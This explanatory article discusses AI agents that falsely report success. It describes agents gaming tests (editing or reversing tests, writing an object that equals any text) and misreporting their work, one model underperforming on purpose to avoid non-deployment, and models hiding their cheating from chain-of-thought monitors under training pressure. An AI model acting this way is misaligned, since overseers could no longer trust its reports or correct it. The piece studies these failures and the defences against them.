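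In about 80 percent of the failed runs, the agent's main fault was not recovering from a tool error or an unsuccessful search. Sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10 percent, it changed records incorrectly, for example by updating the wrong one, and might still report success. These categories describe faults in the work, so they don't show how often agents falsely claimed to have finished. But Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended cleanly after valid actions, and a reader who saw only the final message would have little reason to doubt them.

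Some of these reports must be honest mistakes. An agent that has updated the wrong booking may believe it has finished. Rewarding honesty won't prevent that error, but checking the record again might. Microsoft recommends that agents verify records before they report success, and in the hotel example one more lookup would have shown the empty field.

### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Deliberate false completion is easier to study when real success is impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes coding tasks from two benchmarks and changes the tests so that they contradict the instructions. In one task, the agent has to count the numbers in a range that meet certain conditions. The right answer for one range is 2, but the altered test expects 3. Other altered tests expect two different results from the same call. An agent that follows the instructions cannot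 pass these tests, so any agent that passes has cheated.

The agents could read and edit the tests, although they had instructions not to change them. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and on 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, it cheated on only 2.9 percent of the tasks with one wrong value. Cheating was more common on tasks whose original versions were easy, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which language models also cheated when they were losing at chess.

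An agent can cheat without lying about it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the condition in one test and left a code comment explaining why it thought the test was wrong, so anyone who read the change would have found the cheat. GPT-5 wrote an object that counts as equal to any text, which let two incompatible checks both pass, and its comment described this as support for "flexible equality". The cheating rate counts both cases, so it measures how often agents broke their instructions, not how often they deceived anyone.

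Reviewers can't rely on spotting these cheats afterwards. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 read the records of successful cheats on the SWE-bench tasks, it caught 57 to 65 percent of them. On the short problems, the monitors caught 86 to 89 percent. In one of the SWE-bench cheats that Claude Opus 4 missed, the agent had justified the wrong behaviour as "backward compatibility".

Current models probably cheat less than these did. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If so, the 2025 rates are a poor guide to how often agents cheat now, but the factors that made cheating more or less common may still apply.

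### A way out, and a rule that says to take it

In the main ImpossibleBench experiment, an agent that submitted a failing solution got the test results back and had to try again, up to ten times. Its instructions were to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, but doing so did not end the run. Allowing repeated attempts instead of a single submission raised the average success rate on ordinary tasks from 80 to 83 percent and the cheating rate on contradictory ones from 33 to 38 percent.

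Zhong and colleagues then let the agent end the run by submitting a phrase that flags the task for a human. On tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on ordinary tasks fell only slightly, so the agents seem to have rarely flagged tasks they could have done.

This is some of the best evidence that agents will concede instead of cheating if the software lets them. But the flag is only a fixed phrase. The experiment counted how often agents stopped cheating and didn't test whether they could tell the human what was wrong with the task.

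Stricter instructions also reduced cheating, at least on short problems. GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85 percent of the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks when they were told only to implement the function and leave the tests alone. With a stricter prompt to stop and explain any flawed test, and not to shape the code to pass it, GPT-5's rate fell to 1 percent and o3's to 33 percent. On the longer SWE-bench tasks, the stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 percent.

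Restricting access to the tests is another option. Hiding them reduced cheating to almost nothing but made the agents worse at the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance and worked well on Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. It was less effective against agents that wrote code to recognise a particular test and return the expected result.

Developers also give their models general rules of this kind. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude may simply report that it can't see a way to do a task as specified, and that this is much better than getting round a safeguard. OpenAI's Model Spec, as reorganised in October 2026, makes honesty and transparency one of its five main values. The ImpossibleBench results suggest that such rules have more effect when the software gives the agent an easy way to follow them. On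 long tasks, adding the exit reduced GPT-5's cheating far more than stricter wording did.

### How confessions work

A rule against false reports is hard to enforce if the trainer can't tell which reports are false. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to get that information from the model itself.

The model first answers the user, and a reward model scores the answer for correctness, style, safety and so on. A system message then prompts the model for a confession, which lists every instruction the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, whether the answer followed each of them, and anything the model was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. That score affects only the training of the confession, so nothing in the confession can lower the reward for the answer.

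In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without counting the words properly, and these labels can fool a grader that is bad at counting. In its confession, the model reports that it failed to meet the word counts.

The reward for confessing is separate from the reward for the task, unlike a reward for conceding. An agent can't earn the rewards for both conceding and succeeding, so it will quit if the trainer sets the reward for conceding too high. Confessing doesn't reduce what the agent earns for the task. An agent that passes a test by cheating might earn 1 for the pass and another 1 for admitting how it passed.

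However, an agent that honestly fails the same test still scores less in total than one that cheats, since it gets 0 for the task and 1 for its report. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it, so a trainer who uses them still has to make false completion score worse than conceding.

### Why the truth might pay better

The reward model that scores confessions can also make mistakes, so a model might learn to fool it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that confessing honestly will usually be easier. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest solution has a 10 percent chance of passing, while a cheat has a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader, so the agent does better to cheat. Suppose also that a confession that hides the cheating has a 50 percent chance of fooling its own grader. The agent then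 does better to confess truthfully if that grader accepts true confessions more than half the time. That should be easy, because the agent can point to the exact line where it cheated, and the grader only has to check that line.

OpenAI tested this idea by training a model with a weak grader that scored both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, so the grader got worse at detecting answers that broke the rules. Over the same training, the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed in nearly 100 percent of the cases where it had broken the rules. This is good evidence for the argument, but the task was counting words, where failure is simple to describe and check.

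OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and gave it tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the chance that the model would break its instructions and then fail to confess was 4.4 percent. OpenAI's definition suggests that this is a share of all answers, so the share of violations that the model hid or missed depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 8.8 percent if the model broke its instructions in half of its answers, and 44 percent if it broke them in a tenth.

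According to OpenAI, almost all the missed violations happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. An agent that doesn't know it failed, like the one that updated the wrong booking, would have nothing to confess. Confessions can reveal failures the agent knows about, but finding the rest requires checking the records.

Barak and colleagues later examined a newer training run. Training made the model much more likely to list its bad behaviour as a failure instead of saying that it wasn't sure. It made little difference to confessions about good behaviour, which were already mostly accurate.

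Confessions were less complete in one test, in which researchers told the model that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 percent. This gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. After training, the model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to stay below the limit. A confession may therefore be more reliable about what an agent did than about why. Someone taking over a failed task mostly needs to know what the agent did, although a developer investigating the agent would also want to know why.

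The method is still a proof of concept. OpenAI has used it only in small-scale training, and the published tests cover answers to prompts more than long runs with tools. On a run of several hours, the agent would have to list and judge far more instructions, and its early mistakes might no longer be in its context.

### Could confessing become routine?

A model rewarded for every admission could learn to confess routinely, even to faults it didn't commit. The grader should mark these false admissions as inaccurate. Barak and colleagues' study of confessions supports this approach, since training didn't noticeably increase false admissions.

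A harder problem is that an agent can truthfully admit trivial faults while omitting serious ones. Suppose an agent has tampered with a test in a way that is difficult to explain. If it admits only two small formatting faults, the grader has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the omission. If it explains the tampering, the grader has a 5 percent chance of misunderstanding and marking the confession as wrong. With a score of 1 for an accepted confession and 0 otherwise, the agent averages 0.999 by omitting the tampering and 0.95 by explaining it. It would then learn to produce confessions that look conscientious but leave out the worst thing it did.

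The trainer could add a bonus for the most serious fault that the agent accurately admits. In this example, a bonus of just over 0.05 is enough to make honesty the better choice. Adding the bonus to the task reward would be dangerous, because an agent could earn it by misbehaving and then admitting it. Here the confession's score doesn't affect the training of the answer, so the incentive to misbehave should be much weaker. But the same model produces both the answer and the confession, and nobody has shown that the separation holds with large bonuses.

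Another remedy is to create tasks with a tempting shortcut that the trainer already knows about, so the grader always notices if the agent takes it without saying so. If these tasks make up more than about 5 percent of the cases where the agent tampers, failing to report the tampering becomes a worse choice on average than reporting it. This works only if the agent can't tell the prepared tasks from the others.

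People might also stop reading an agent's admissions if every finished job comes with ten minor caveats. But the confession is separate from the answer, so it doesn't have to go to the user. A developer can have software scan thousands of confessions for serious faults, while the user gets a short report.

Confession training leaves the reward for cheating unchanged, though some worry that letting an agent confess without penalty gives it permission to cheat. The trainer can use the confessions to find and repair weak tests. Later runs that try the same trick will then fail whether or not the agent confesses, so the repair removes the reward for cheating without singling out the agents that confessed.

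### What happens when admissions are punished

A trainer might take the shortcut of penalising an agent whenever it admits to cheating. Google did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that the company applied a penalty for cheating to a model's written reasoning, the notes the model makes before it answers.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The figures come from a small training run that wasn't part of any production model.

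| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about cheating in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest cheating | up 26% |
| Share of cheats that the reasoning didn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The penalty made the model talk less about cheating, but didn't make it cheat less. If the 26 percent rise reflects the number of cheats, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. So the 61 percent drop in wording overstates how many cheats the model stopped mentioning. Much of the drop probably came from the model discussing its cheats more briefly.

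Google also did a similar run in which the penalty didn't take the model's reasoning into account, and the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before. This makes it likely that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, though the size of the effect is uncertain because there was only one small run of each kind.

OpenAI had earlier tried the same thing on purpose. *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that a second model could catch a coding agent's cheating much more reliably by reading its reasoning than by seeing only its actions and answers. Adding that monitor to the reward produced better agents when the training pressure was light. Under heavier pressure, the agents kept cheating but learned to leave their intentions out of the reasoning, so the monitor lost much of its value.

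Suppose an undetected cheat earns a reward of 1, a cheat that the trainer catches earns −0.5, and a cheat that the agent admits earns 0. If the trainer catches a hidden cheat with probability *c*, hiding it earns 1 − 1.5*c* on average, so admitting it is better only when *c* is above two-thirds. A monitor that caught 86 percent of cheats would be good enough, but the one that caught 57 to 65 percent in the harder ImpossibleBench tasks would not, and an agent trained with it would learn to cheat and keep quiet.

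If a trainer penalises a cheat that came to light only because the agent reported it, the agent will learn to stop reporting. Penalties should therefore depend on evidence that the agent doesn't control, such as a hidden test or the final state of a database. A trainer who finds a cheat that way can penalise it whether or not the agent admitted it.

A company also punishes admissions of ordinary failure if it restarts or downgrades every agent that concedes, accepts every claim of success, and then trains on those results. Ending that punishment removes one reason to make false statements, but it won't eliminate every false statement. The assistant in the refund test invented a reason for a late claim even though it faced no such penalty.

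### What a useful failure report contains

A useful failure report includes enough detail that the next person or agent doesn't have to start from scratch. "I was unable to complete the task" may be honest, but it lacks that detail. On the invoice task, a useful report could have four parts.

| Part of the report | On the invoice task | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent tried | It fixed a bug in the invoice code and reran the test. | Compare the report with the log of commands. |
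| The obstacle | The payments service refuses access without a key. | Repeat the failed request in a clean copy. |
| The state left behind | One file has changed, and the test still fails. | Compare all files with the originals and rerun the test. |
| What would unblock the task | Someone needs to supply a key that can read invoices. | Supply a key and continue the run. |

A reader can check the log to see whether the agent invented any of the steps in its report. The log is less helpful for deciding which steps the report should include. A full list would be as long as the log, so the report should focus on the attempts that someone else would likely repeat.

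Repeating the failed request shows that the error is real, but not that it caused the task to fail. The agent might have hit a harmless error and blamed it for the lack of progress. A stronger test is to supply whatever the agent reported missing and run the task again. If the new run succeeds, the agent was right about the obstacle. If it fails, there may have been a second obstacle, or the attempt may have been unlucky, so one failure doesn't prove that the report was wrong. This check requires another run, so a trainer could reserve it for a random sample of reports.

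The report should also say "I couldn't find a key" instead of "there is no key", and list the places the agent searched.

An agent may not know what state it has left behind. TechRadar's *Current LLMs introduce substantial errors when editing work documents* describes a study by Microsoft researchers in which leading models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, corrupted an average of 25 percent of a document's content by the end of a long series of edits. The researchers asked the models to make each change and then reverse it, so any remaining difference from the original was damage. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* explains that this is a controlled test of how well information survives, so the 25 percent isn't an estimate of the damage in everyday use. But the result shows why an agent's claim to have undone its changes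 should be checked against a saved copy.

The software around the agent can produce part of the failure report. It can list the commands, attach the changed files and rerun the test, and those parts will be right even if the agent is confused or dishonest. The agent then only has to explain the obstacle and advise how to remove it. A judge can check the wording with narrow questions like those ThinkingBox uses, such as "Does the report state that the test still fails?" This is safer than asking whether the report seems honest, because a well-written false report could seem honest too.

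The agent also needs a chance to write the report, even when a limit or an outside monitor ends the run. The software could reserve enough tokens for one last turn, remove the agent's tools and ask it what blocked the work. OpenAI already requests confessions similarly, with a message after the answer, but its published tests don't cover agents interrupted partway through a task.
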